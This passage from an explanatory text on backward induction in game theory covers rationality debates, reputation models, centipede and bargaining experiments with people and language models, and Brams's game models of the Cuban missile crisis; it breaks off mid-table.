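Halpern concludes in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* that Aumann and Stalnaker are both right, but differ over what it means for a player to be rational if play reached a node. Aumann holds the player's actual knowledge fixed, while Stalnaker considers the most similar situation in which play does reach the node, where the player may have different beliefs.

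### Aumann's replies

Aumann called the argument from Bob's surprise unsound, and in 1998 he gave a second proof that avoids it. The new proof assumes only that players are rational at the nodes that play actually reaches, which he calls material rationality. This assumption is enough for backward induction in the centipede game, though not in every game.

If material rationality is common knowledge at the start, the furthest node that play can reach is node 1. If it were node 3, Bob would know that play would go no further, so by continuing at node 2 he would knowingly accept 3 when he could have 4. The same argument rules out nodes 2 and 4, and Bob never continues at node 4 because he would knowingly take 5 instead of 6. Aumann points out that this proof relies on what happens before a node, with no claim about what anyone would do after an impossible move.

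It does depend on when the players know things. In one of Aumann's examples, Bob starts out unsure whether Ann's strategy is to continue at node 1 and stop at node 3, or to stop at node 1 but continue at node 3 if the game got there. Bob should stop against the first strategy and continue against the second, so before the game he knows of no strategy better than continuing. Once Ann has continued, he knows that she has the first strategy and that he should stop. If the definition of rationality used only what Bob knew before the game, he could continue and still count as rational. Aumann therefore judges each choice by what the player knows when making it. He says he has made mistakes in this area "on more than one occasion".

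Both proofs rely on knowledge that can't turn out to be false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics instead assumed common belief, which a player can revise when an opponent does something unexpected. The distinction is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, but requiring knowledge makes the theorem harder to apply, since people in a real conflict may well be wrong about each other.

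In *Counterfactuals in wonderland* (2005), Dov Samet, another game theorist, made fun of Aumann's 1995 argument. In Aumann's model, players know that if anyone left the path, everyone would follow backward induction again from the next node. Samet compares them to Humpty Dumpty, who is sure that he won't fall and just as sure that the king's men would put him back together if he did. He grants that Aumann may define rationality this way, but notes that this judges players by their choices in situations they know they will never face. The two sides later came somewhat closer when Binmore argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim is justifiable if "knowledge" has a suitably different meaning.

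### Certainty that may be mistaken

Ben-Porath replaced knowledge with certainty, meaning belief with probability 1, which can be false. He assumed that at the start everyone is certain that everyone is rational, certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on. A player who then sees something they thought impossible may adopt any new belief that fits what has happened.

He proved that, in games where no player is indifferent between any two endings, the analyst can find the possible outcomes by eliminating strategies:

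1. Once only, delete every weakly dominated strategy, meaning one for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.
2. Then repeatedly delete every strongly dominated strategy, meaning one that is not a best choice under any belief about the strategies that remain.

In the four-move centipede, the first step deletes only Bob's strategy of always continuing. Ann then has no reason to continue at node 3, so the second step deletes her strategy of always continuing. No other strategies are deleted, because stopping and continuing at node 2 give Bob the same result if Ann stops at node 1. The game can therefore end only at node 1, 2 or 3. The result is the same for any payoffs ranked in the same order.

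The game could end at node 3 if Bob is certain at the start that Ann will stop at once. When she continues, he decides that she must be choosing at random, so he continues too. Ann is in fact rational and thought he might react this way, and she stops at node 3 with 4. Both players were certain at the start that both were rational, and Bob was wrong about Ann's rationality only after her first move.

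The same assumption weakens the prediction in the original crisis between a soft Challenger and a soft Defender. The first step deletes "challenge and fight", and later steps delete nothing. Conceding survives because a plan to concede doesn't affect the Defender's outcome if the Challenger accepts the status quo, and the Defender may be certain that it will. If the Challenger challenges anyway, the Defender may conclude that the Challenger is irrational and might fight, and so concede. Initial certainty of rationality therefore excludes only war, leaving the status quo, a concession and a back-down as possible outcomes, whereas backward induction predicts the status quo alone.

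In games with two moves, initial certainty still gives the backward-induction outcome, because nobody can be surprised before the last choice and then act on it. Asheim (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, points out that with more moves, initial certainty can fail to give this outcome even if each player moves only once. Someone surprised by the first player may start to doubt the third, who has done nothing unusual. That seems less reasonable than Bob's doubts about Ann, who made the strange move herself.

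Ben-Porath found two ways to strengthen his assumption. If players are also commonly certain that every move carries a small chance of a slip, they choose their backward-induction strategies, since they can attribute any surprise to a slip and go on trusting each other's reasoning. In the centipede, Ann stops at once if the players are instead commonly certain that nobody rules out what is actually true. So she continues at node 1 only if someone is certain of something false or thinks another player might be.

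### Looking for a rational explanation

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi took a different approach in 2002 by restricting how players may explain surprises. A player strongly believes something if they are certain of it at the start and stay certain at every node where it could still be true. Players who strongly believe that an opponent is rational keep believing it as long as some rational strategy fits the opponent's moves. The full assumption has many layers, since players also strongly believe that the others reason like this, and so on. After a surprise, a player gives up only the layers that the surprise contradicts.

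At node 2, Bob can't keep every layer of belief in rationality, because an Ann who had reasoned all the way through would have stopped at node 1. But he can still believe that she is rational, that she thinks he is rational, and that she wrongly expects him to continue. An Ann with those beliefs would stop at node 3, so Bob stops at node 2. Ann foresees this and stops at node 1.

In the crisis, the Defender must consider whether a rational Challenger could have issued a challenge. A rational Challenger could have done so if it hoped for a concession and planned to back down otherwise. The Defender therefore resists, and the status quo remains.

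This reasoning is a form of forward induction, as in Guarino's example of the concert and the football match. In games with perfect information and no relevant ties, it always leads to the backward-induction outcome if the model allows for every belief the players might hold.

*Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (2010) contrasts strong belief in rationality with common belief in future rationality, under which players expect everyone to choose rationally from now on, whatever they did before. Bob would stop at node 2 under either assumption. Under strong belief, he stops because he has found a rational motive for Ann's move, which belief in future rationality doesn't require.

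### A one per cent doubt

So far Ann and Bob have been sure of each other's rankings. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that play in chain-store games can change a lot if the newcomers are slightly unsure what the chain wants.

Suppose the chain has a 1% chance of being "tough", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing and always fights. An ordinary chain has the payoffs given earlier. Working back from the last town, let p be the probability that the newcomer there assigns to the chain being tough.

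In the last town, an ordinary chain shares. The newcomer expects 2(1 − p) from entering and 1 from staying out, so it stays out if p is above 1/2.

In the second-last town, an ordinary chain may want to look tough. A price war costs it $2 million there but saves it $3 million if the last newcomer then stays out. Suppose p is below 1/2 at this point. If an ordinary chain always fought, the last newcomer would learn nothing from a price war and would enter anyway. In equilibrium, the ordinary chain therefore fights just often enough that a chain that has fought has a probability of 1/2 of being tough. The overall chance of a price war is then 2p. The newcomer in the second-last town stays out if that chance is above 1/2, so p must be above 1/4.

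The threshold halves again with each earlier town, to 1/8, 1/16 and so on. It is about 1.6% six towns from the end and 0.8% seven from the end. With a 1% doubt, the first 14 newcomers stay out, and newcomers enter only when six or fewer towns remain. An ordinary chain makes $70 million from the first 14 towns alone. With 1,000 towns, the first 994 newcomers would stay out.

These results depend on the sizes of the payoffs. Suppose the newcomers could make only $0.2 million elsewhere. They still rank sharing first, the other business second and a price war last, but the last newcomer now stays out only if p is above 0.9, and each earlier town multiplies the threshold by 0.9 instead of by 1/2. The threshold 20 towns from the end is about 12%, so the 1% doubt doesn't keep out the first newcomer unless the chain has at least 44 towns.

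Also in 1982, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson proved a similar result for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. If they play a known number of rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last one, and backward induction then rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

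Suppose one player gives a small probability to the other being committed to "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. The number of rounds in which anyone defects then has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and on that probability, but not on the length of the game. If the game is long enough, the players therefore cooperate in most rounds. An ordinary player has a reason to act like a tit-for-tat player until near the end, because defecting would reveal that the player is not committed to tit for tat and lead to a long run of mutual defection.

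These results are consistent with Aumann's theorem, which assumes that the players know each other's rankings for certain. But they mean that a forecaster can't treat a very small doubt as harmless in a long game. The kind of doubt also matters. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that a theorist can choose which unusual type the players fear and so support almost any result that gives each player more than they could guarantee alone. A forecaster who explains cooperation by such a fear therefore needs independent evidence that the players had it.

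### Real opponents

These theorems are conditional, so a player who continues at node 1 of the centipede shows only that some assumption was false. Ann may care about Bob's payoff, in which case the tree has the wrong rankings. She may expect Bob to misread her, or she may not have thought it through. The theorems don't show which explanation is right, or how likely a particular government or company is to meet their conditions. Binmore reasonably objects to theorists who use the strength of their assumptions to dismiss experiments. If common knowledge of rationality never occurs among real people, a theorem about it isn't a forecast of what they will do.

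A forecaster can use the proofs to see how much a prediction assumes. In a tree with two moves, the first player only has to be confident that the second will act on their own ranking. Each further move requires another layer of knowledge about what other players know, so a prediction from a long tree is less trustworthy than one from a short tree, even if every ranking is correct.

The forecaster must also judge how the players would interpret a move that the solution rules out. In the crisis, the Defender might take an unexpected challenge for a blunder, a bluff or a sign that the Challenger would rather fight than back down. It would resist in the first two cases and concede in the third. The Defender ranks the four outcomes the same way in all three cases, so the forecaster needs other evidence, such as how the Defender reacted the last time a rival surprised it.

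## Experiments with people and with language models

Laboratory experiments make it easier to tell whether a prediction failed because the assumed rankings were wrong or because the players did not reason backward. Experimenters design the game tree, tell everyone the payoffs and pay players in cash according to where the game ends. They can't be sure that players care only about their own money, but they know far more about the game than anyone does about a real crisis.

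### The centipede game for money

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, paid students to play the centipede game. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine, describes the basic version, which starts with one pot of 40 cents and one of 10 cents. The first player can take the larger pot and leave the smaller one to the other player, or pass, which doubles both pots and gives the other player the choice. If nobody has taken the larger pot after four turns, the first player gets $6.40 and the second gets $1.60. Under backward induction, the first player takes the 40 cents at once.

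Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, put the share who stopped at the first move at roughly 5%. Of the 138 students, one took the money at every opportunity and nine always passed. In sessions with six turns or larger payoffs, 10 to 20% of games still went to the end. One student earned $75 in under an hour, whereas taking 40 cents in each of ten games would have paid $7, including $3 for turning up.

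The students met a new opponent in every game, and those who had lost out began to take earlier, so later games ended sooner. A replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), found that play moved towards the subgame-perfect outcome somewhat faster than in the original.

McKelvey and Palfrey first explained the passing by assuming that a few players were altruists and that everyone knew this. A selfish player can then gain by passing early and posing as an altruist, much as an ordinary player gains by posing as a tit-for-tat player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This model, which also allowed for mistakes, fitted the data well.

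They then tested it, together with the graduate student Mark Fey, on a centipede in which the money never grows. The two pots start out equal, and each pass moves a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. The shares work out like this:

| Turn at which someone stops | Player who stops | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 21.1% |

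When the total is fixed, passing can't make the pair richer, and someone who likes equal shares should stop immediately, so altruists and selfish players have the same best move. According to Engineering & Science, more than half of the games went past the first turn. After that turn, people stopped much sooner than in the growing version, and every game ended early. The prospect of growth therefore accounts for much of the passing in the original game, but a few altruists can't account for all of it.

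### Two studies of chess players

Chess players are practiced at looking ahead, so they ought to be the people most likely to use backward induction. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players play the growing version of the centipede game, and 69% stopped at the first move. Every player with the title of Grandmaster, the highest in chess, stopped there.

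Levitt and colleagues closely copied this experiment at two American tournaments in 2008, with 206 players. Stopping at the first node gave the first player $4 and the second $1, and the amounts doubled with each move, up to $256 and $64 if nobody stopped. Only 3.9% of the 102 pairs stopped at the first node. None of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first stopped there, whereas all 26 did in the earlier study.

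The same people also played "race to 100", in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total. Whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10, and the other gets nothing. A player who brings the total to 90 will win, because the opponent can then reach only 91 to 99. By the same reasoning, 80, 70 and so on down to 10 are also winning totals, so the second player can always force a win. Generosity and guesses about the opponent do not affect the best move, which makes this a much purer test of backward reasoning.

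In 57% of pairs, one player reached the winning numbers at the first chance and stayed on them. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either this race game or a variant of it. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped. The fifteen passed about 84% of the time in that game, almost exactly as often as players who had shown no skill in the race games. Passing in the centipede game is therefore poor evidence that someone can't reason backward.

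The two studies conflict, but both groups of chess players may have reasoned well about the opponents they expected. Suppose the first player thinks the second will continue with probability q, and plans to stop at the third node, where the first player gets $16. Continuing then yields 2(1 − q) + 16q dollars on average, which is more than the $4 from stopping immediately if q is above 1/7. Among Levitt and colleagues' players, about nine in ten continued at the second node, and first players who continued earned $44.85 on average. But in a group where nearly everyone expects everyone else to stop, stopping is the better choice.

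A follow-up laboratory experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij provides some evidence for this. Chess players stopped immediately less often when they faced students, and students played closer to the equilibrium when they faced chess players.

It is still unclear why the two groups of chess players would have had such different expectations. Levitt and colleagues mention that tournament players often cooperate, for example by agreeing on a draw in advance or splitting the prize 60-40. One Grandmaster said of his anonymous opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him." The players in their study, unlike the earlier ones, met the same partner in three games, but this can't explain the gap, because pairs who played the centipede first stopped at once even less often, in 1.9% of cases.

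### Changing the amounts but not the order

Backward induction uses only the order of the payoffs, so changing their sizes without changing their order should not affect how people play. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) tested this with students at the University of Virginia who played each game once, for money, with an anonymous partner.

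In one of their games, here with Ann and Bob as the players, Ann chooses between a safe move, which ends the game, and a risky one. After the risky move, Bob can punish Ann at some cost to himself or choose not to. The game's two versions differ only in what Bob gets if he punishes. Payoffs are in cents.

| Ending | Ann | Bob, if punishing is costly | Bob, if punishing is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
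| Ann plays safe | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Ann takes the risk, Bob punishes | 60 | 10 | 48 |
| Ann takes the risk, Bob lets it go | 90 | 50 | 50 |

Bob prefers Ann to play safe, but once she has taken the risk, he earns more by letting it go. Each player ranks the three endings the same way in both versions. In both, the backward-induction outcome is that Ann takes the risk and Bob lets it go.

When punishing cost Bob 40 cents, 88% of the people playing Ann took the risk and nobody punished them. When it cost 2 cents, the 25 pairs split about evenly among the three endings. Predictions based only on the rankings would have been right for 88% of pairs in the first version and about a third in the second.

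In another pair of games, Ann's risky move can also help Bob. Ann gets 80 cents if she plays safe, 90 if she takes the risk and Bob lets it go, and 20 if he punishes her. Bob gets 50 cents if she plays safe and 70 if he lets the risky move go. If he punishes her, he gets 10 cents in the first version and 68 in the second. In the second version he therefore ranks punishing above the safe ending, but he never has to choose between those two. The share of player pairs who reached the backward-induction outcome, in which Ann takes the risk and Bob lets it go, fell from 84% in the first version to 36% in the second.

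Goeree and Holt then multiplied all the payoffs by five, except that punishing still cost Bob only 2 cents. This time every ranking stayed the same as in the cheap version. The share reaching the backward-induction outcome fell again, to 16%, and 80% of the Anns played safe. Ann could now gain 50 cents by taking the risk, but she would lose $3 if Bob gave up 2 cents to punish her.

A defender of backward induction can reply that monetary payoffs aren't the same as preferences. In the first game, Ann's risky move costs Bob 10 cents. For another 2 cents he can take 30 from her, and some people might enjoy that. If so, they rank punishing first, and backward induction predicts their choice correctly once the analyst uses that ranking. This defence of the theory is reasonable, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because the forecaster would have had to know that a 38-cent change in one payoff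 reverses some people's preferences. It is also less convincing in the second game, where Ann's move does Bob a favour.

Goeree and Holt conclude that people often believe threats that would cost little to carry out, and apparently should. The first game supports the second claim less than their conclusion suggests. About half of the players in Ann's role who took the risk were punished, so risk-takers averaged roughly 75 cents, slightly more than the 70 cents from playing safe.

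Behaviour can also change much less than predicted. In a two-round bargaining game from the same study, one player proposes how to split $5. If the second player rejects the split, the money shrinks and the second player makes the last proposal. When it shrinks to $2, the first player should demand $3, and people demanded $2.83 on average. When it shrinks to 50 cents, the first player should demand $4.50, but the average demand rose only to $3.38, and 28 of 30 people demanded less than $4.50.

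Equilibrium did no better at predicting play with cardinal payoffs. As in the earlier example of randomising, changing only Row's payoffs in a two-by-two game should change Column's probabilities but not Row's. The Virginia students first played a symmetric game with payoffs of 40 and 80 cents, in which 48% of the Row players chose the top row. Goeree and Holt then raised one of Row's top-row payoffs from 80 cents to $3.20. In equilibrium, Row should still have chosen each row half the time, but 96% of the Row players chose the top one. Column players came close to the equilibrium prediction, with 16% choosing the left column compared with a predicted 12.5%.

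### Watching people look ahead

In 2002 Eric Johnson and colleagues found a way to observe the reasoning more directly. Two players bargained over $5 by alternating offers for up to three rounds, and the money halved after each rejection. In the third round, the first player could keep nearly all of the remaining $1.25. The second player would therefore have to offer that much of the $2.50 in the second round, and would keep the other $1.25. So the first player should open by offering $1.25.

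The experimenters hid the amounts in boxes on a computer screen, and players had to open them with the mouse. Someone using backward induction would start with the last round. Most players concentrated on the first round, and some never opened the boxes for the later ones. Offers averaged a little over $2. Against a computer opponent, which gives people much less reason to be generous, offers fell only part of the way towards $1.25. After the experimenters taught the players to reason backward, they looked at the later rounds first and their offers came close to $1.25. Levitt and colleagues cite this study as evidence that limited reasoning and concern for others both play a part.

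People can also discover backward induction without a teacher. Levitt and colleagues describe experiments by Uri Gneezy, Aldo Rustichini and Alexander Vostroknutov with shorter races, to 15 or 17. Players began by reasoning forward and switched to reasoning backward as they gained experience. Martin Dufwenberg, Ramya Sundaram and David Butler found that playing an easy race first made people more likely to realise that a harder one has a solution.

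The chess players did much worse when the pattern was harder to spot, even though the reasoning was identical. They also raced to 100 with numbers from 1 to 10, where the winning totals are 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89. Only 12.6% of pairs solved this version on the first move, compared with 57% at the first chance in the version with round numbers. Practice on the round numbers helped. Nearly 30% of pairs who had played the easier version first solved the harder one by the total of 12, about twice the share among the other pairs. Playing the centipede first seems to have hurt. Among pairs who began with a race game, 20% solved the harder version on the first move, compared with 6% of those who began with the centipede. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the centipede put players in a cooperative frame of mind, though fatigue may also have contributed.

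### Shallow reasoning, kindness and mistakes

The experiments leave three main explanations for why people depart from backward induction: they look only a few steps ahead, they care about the other player, or they make mistakes, though less often when a mistake would lose them more.

Theorists often describe limited foresight with "level-k" reasoning, where k is the number of steps a player thinks through. In the six-move centipede that the chess players played, a level-0 player ignores the opponent and aims for their own highest payoff, so the first player always passes and the second stops at node 6. A level-1 first player expects this and stops at node 5. A level-2 second player expects that and stops at node 4. By the same reasoning, the first player stops at node 3 at level 3 and doesn't stop immediately until level 5.

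Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, simulated a population in which players copy strategies that earn more. Each step of reasoning could introduce an error, so players who reasoned many steps ahead did badly. When the researchers set the error rate to match McKelvey and Palfrey's data, two steps became the most common depth under strong selection, and the strategy of stopping as early as possible never took over. The simulation shows that players who never stop immediately can do well among others who think only a few steps ahead, but it can't show how the students in McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment actually thought.

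Level-k reasoning of this kind uses only rankings, because each player picks the best reply to one definite plan. It therefore can't explain why people respond to the size of the payoffs in Goeree and Holt's games. It also doesn't explain why some people pass at the last move of the centipede, when there are no later moves to predict. Of the chess players who reached node 6, 37% passed, which cost them $64 and gave their partner $224 more. This looks like kindness, or a reward for earlier generosity.

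Kindness can explain why people pass at the last node, but not why they pass when the money doesn't grow, or why chess players miss the winning move in a race where only one player gets paid. It also doesn't explain why teaching people backward induction changed their offers in the bargaining experiment, since the teaching gave them no new reason to be selfish.

### When mistakes depend on their cost

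The theory of costly mistakes is called quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed it in the 1990s, partly to explain the centipede results. It replaces the rule "always choose the best action" with a probability for every action. In the usual version, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the player's expected payoff from a, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the player picks the best action almost every time. It is an equilibrium because the expected payoffs have to take the other players' mistakes into account.

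Goeree and Holt's first game is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose λ = 0.1, with payoffs in cents. When punishing costs Bob 40 cents, he does it with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 2%. When it costs 2 cents, the probability is 1/(1 + e^0.2), or 45%. Ann takes this into account. In the cheap version, the risky move earns her 0.55 × 90 + 0.45 × 60 = 76.5 cents on average, which is only 6.5 cents more than playing safe. She therefore takes the risk with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.65)), or about 66%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each ending:

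| Ending | Costly punishment, model | Costly punishment, observed | Cheap punishment, model | Cheap punishment, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays safe | 12% | 12% | 34% | about a third |
| Bob punishes | 2% | none | 30% | about a third |
| Bob lets it go | 86% | 88% | 36% | about a third |

The fit is very good, but a fairly good fit is to be expected when an analyst can try different values of λ. The second pair of games is a harder test of the same value. With λ = 0.1, the model predicts that only 10% of the Anns take the risk in the cheap version, but nearly half did. It also predicts that the Bobs punish more often than they did. Goeree and Holt suggest that the Bobs punish less in that game because Ann's risky move does them no harm. If they are right, a model that includes only mistakes leaves out the effect of resentment.

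Engineering & Science reports that quantal response also fits both kinds of centipede game. Players who expect others to make mistakes have a reason to pass early. "You don't have to hypothesize altruists or other extraneous factors," Palfrey told the magazine. The chess players at node 6 are harder to explain this way, because more than a third of them passed there even though it was an expensive mistake.

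Quantal response needs cardinal payoffs. Bob's three payoffs have the same ranks in both versions of the first game, so putting ranks into the formula would give the same prediction for both, which would be wrong for at least one. The formula also depends on the units, because converting cents to dollars changes the probabilities unless the analyst also multiplies λ by 100. To use it for a crisis, a forecaster has to supply both the payoffs and λ, and has no earlier rounds of the same crisis from which to estimate them.

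### Language models at the centipede

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on language models, partly to see whether models could stand in for human subjects. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about rational decisions. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, did no better than random guessing once the questions required it to find a best response to an opponent's action.

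Newer models choose more consistently, but their choices differ from model to model. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on a six-move centipede game in which the money grows by the same amount each turn and whoever stops gets 75% of it. If nobody stops, both players get nothing in one version and split the final amount equally in the other. Under backward induction, the first player stops at the first move in both versions.

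| Model | Usual behaviour |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B | stop at most nodes, almost without exception |
| GPT-5.4 | stops from the third node onwards |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B | become less likely to stop at the fourth node |
| GPT-5.1 | never stops in the version with an equal split; stops mainly in the second half of the other |

The eighth model was Qwen3.5 27B. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 came out less than six months apart, but one is among the most cooperative players and the other is fairly selfish, so a study of the older model would not have predicted how its successor plays.

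Stopping at nearly every node isn't good evidence of backward induction. The researchers asked about each node separately and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so a model that picked the larger immediate payoff would have made the same choices. Two of the three models that behaved this way, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B, had less than a 23% chance of success on a comprehension test about the rules. The experiment doesn't show what these models would do with reasoning switched on, and none of the eight models tested was among the strongest available by late 2026.

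The models were poor substitutes for people. The researchers compared them with 164 people who had played one version of the game and 162 who had played the other. People passed more in the version that could end in an equal split, although the backward-induction solution is the same in both. Most models' choices hardly changed between versions. The models' choices also varied much less than people's did.

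Saponara and colleagues then gave each model the answers that real participants had given in a separate task about sharing points with a stranger, and told it to act accordingly. Models with more generous profiles generally stopped less often, as generous people do, and the match with human behaviour improved by up to 70%. Even so, in the version that ends with nothing, tossing a coin at every node came closer to the human results than six of the eight models did, and identifying the other two required human data.

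A different weakness appears in games with hidden information. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated matrix games, a form of poker and a game about finding an impostor. They trained simple statistical tools to read information about the opponent from the models' internal activity. This information was usually more accurate than what the models wrote when asked, but the models often failed to choose the best action based on it. Doing so would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. These games don't test backward induction, but the results suggest that a model's ability to describe a game correctly is not a reliable way to predict its next move.

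### From cents to crises

Governments may well reason further ahead than students in an hour-long session, because they have advisers and weeks to think, and a mistake can cost them far more than $64. In other ways, though, backward induction is easier in the laboratory than in a crisis. Players know the rules and the payoffs, and in many experiments they can practise. A government rarely faces the same crisis twice, and results from the race games suggest that skill gained in one setting may not carry over even to a very similar one.

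Higher stakes don't necessarily bring behaviour closer to the prediction either. When Goeree and Holt multiplied the payoffs by five, fewer people followed it, because Ann had more to lose while Bob still gained only 2 cents by acting sensibly. A crisis can have the same structure. In the original crisis game, backward induction predicts that the Defender will resist a soft Challenger, whether war is slightly or far worse for that Challenger than backing down. The laboratory results suggest that real Defenders would treat these two cases very differently. If the Challenger barely prefers backing down to war, a Defender who fears that the Challenger will act out of anger or by mistake may concede, even if it knows the Challenger's ranking perfectly.

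A forecaster doesn't need to assign a utility to every outcome. For each choice in the tree, it helps to ask how much the player would lose by choosing differently and how much that would hurt the other players. A prediction is fairly safe where the player would lose a lot by choosing differently. It is weakest where a player must risk a great deal on an opponent's slight preference, and a ranking alone can't show which choices are like that.

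The percentages in these experiments, such as the 88% of students who ignored a costly threat, are a poor guide to how many governments would do the same. Experiments with known payoffs also can't measure how often governments misjudge each other's rankings.

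## Reconstructing past crises from ranked outcomes

An analyst who turns a historical crisis into a game has to decide who the players were, what each could do, what could result, and how each player ranked the results. Evidence for the rankings comes from letters, speeches, memoirs, minutes and sometimes secret recordings. Analysts also infer rankings from what governments did, which is riskier, because a ranking inferred from a choice will naturally explain that choice.

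The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a common example. The United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately assured Khrushchev that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

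### Two American rankings for Cuba

The political scientist Steven Brams reduces the Cuban missile crisis to two choices. The United States can blockade Cuba or bomb the missile sites, and the Soviet Union can withdraw its missiles or keep them. *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (Brams, 2001) compares two versions of this game, ranking outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | Soviet rank | US rank in Chicken | US rank in "Alternative" |
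|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade, missiles withdrawn | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Blockade, missiles kept | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Air strike, missiles being withdrawn | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Air strike, missiles kept | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Chicken, named after a contest between two drivers on a collision course, is the usual model of such a crisis. In this version, nuclear war results if the Soviets refuse to withdraw their missiles and the United States launches an air strike on the missiles. Chicken has two Nash equilibria, and in each, one side gets its best outcome while the other gets its second-worst. The actual compromise is not an equilibrium, because either side could gain by switching to its tougher option.

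Brams thinks Chicken gets the American ranking wrong. Kennedy offered to lift the blockade and promise not to invade if the missiles left, which suggests he preferred the compromise to bombing missiles already being withdrawn. His brother Robert said, "If they did not remove those bases, we would remove them." Brams takes this as evidence that the United States preferred a strike to letting the missiles stay. Robert Kennedy also called an immediate attack "a Pearl Harbor in reverse", so Brams ranks a strike on departing missiles low, as a "dishonourable" action.

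Some of these quotations are better evidence than others. Robert Kennedy made the threat about the bases to the Soviet ambassador, and a bluffing government would have said the same thing. His remark about Pearl Harbor is more convincing, because he was arguing against an option his own side was considering.

The Alternative game also leaves out nuclear war. The US Air Force estimated that a strike had a 90% chance of destroying all the missiles, and Kennedy put the chance of war during the crisis between one in three and even. A strike was therefore a gamble, and ranking it first requires an assumption about how much risk Kennedy would accept.

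### The theory of moves

Alternative has no Nash equilibrium unless the players randomise. From each of the four outcomes, one side would gain by switching, and following these switches leads round in a circle. Brams developed the theory of moves partly for games like this. Its rules are:

1. Play starts at one of the outcomes, called the initial state.
2. Either player may move by switching its own strategy. The other may then respond, and they continue to alternate until someone whose turn it is stays put.
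3. Only the final state counts, so players gain and lose nothing on the way.
4. If play returns to the initial state, it ends there. A player doesn't start a sequence that would only lead back to the start.
5. If one player wants to move from the initial state and the other wants to stay, the move goes ahead.

Players use backward induction, based only on how each player ranks the outcomes, to work out where each possible sequence of moves would end. An outcome is a nonmyopic equilibrium if players would stay there or would move to it from some other starting point.

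In Cuba, Brams starts play just after the blockade, with the missiles still in place. Suppose the United States moves first. It could bomb the sites, the Soviets could then withdraw, the Americans could go back to the blockade, and the Soviets could go back to keeping missiles in Cuba. Working backward through this sequence gives:

1. After the return to a blockade, the Soviets would bring the missiles back, for 4 instead of 3. Play would end where it began.
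2. The United States foresees this and doesn't return to the blockade. It stops after the strike and the withdrawal, for 2 instead of 1.
3. The Soviets, once bombed, therefore withdraw, for 2 instead of 1.
4. The United States bombs, for 2 instead of 1.

Both sides end up with their second-worst outcome. If the Soviets instead move first and withdraw, the United States has no reason to bomb, because that would give it 2 instead of 3. The result is the compromise.

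The Soviets move first because waiting would leave them worse off. They start with their best outcome, and the sequence that begins with their withdrawal gives them only 3, but if they wait, the United States bombs and they end up with 2. Brams and Ismail (2021), in *Every Normal-Form Game Has a Pareto-Optimal Nonmyopic Equilibrium*, make this step a separate convention, under which a player gives up its present position if the other player is about to move and moving first would lead to a better outcome for both.

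In Brams's ranking, the United States would rather bomb departing missiles than let the Soviets keep them. The answer depends on this comparison, but Brams quotes no evidence for it. If these two outcomes swap places, the United States no longer stops at step 2. Play would return to the start, so the Americans don't bomb, and the Soviets have no reason to withdraw. Robert Kennedy's remark about Pearl Harbor fits the swapped ranking at least as well as it fits Brams's. Swapping the United States' top two outcomes instead would not change the result.

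Brams admits that it is hard to imagine the Soviets reinstalling missiles after a withdrawal and an air strike. He finds that if they couldn't, the sequence that begins with an American strike would also lead to the compromise. But this still requires the United States to switch from an air strike back to a blockade, as if the bombing hadn't happened.

### The 57 conflict games

Brams and Ismail look at every game with two players, two strategies each and no ties. There are 78 such games, not counting those that differ only in their labels. In 21 of them, one outcome is best for both players, and the other 57 involve some conflict.

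In 45 of the 57, at least one outcome gives each player its best or second-best result. Brams and Ismail call such an outcome cooperative, and in 44 of the 45 games it is a nonmyopic equilibrium. The exception is this game, with Row's rank first:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
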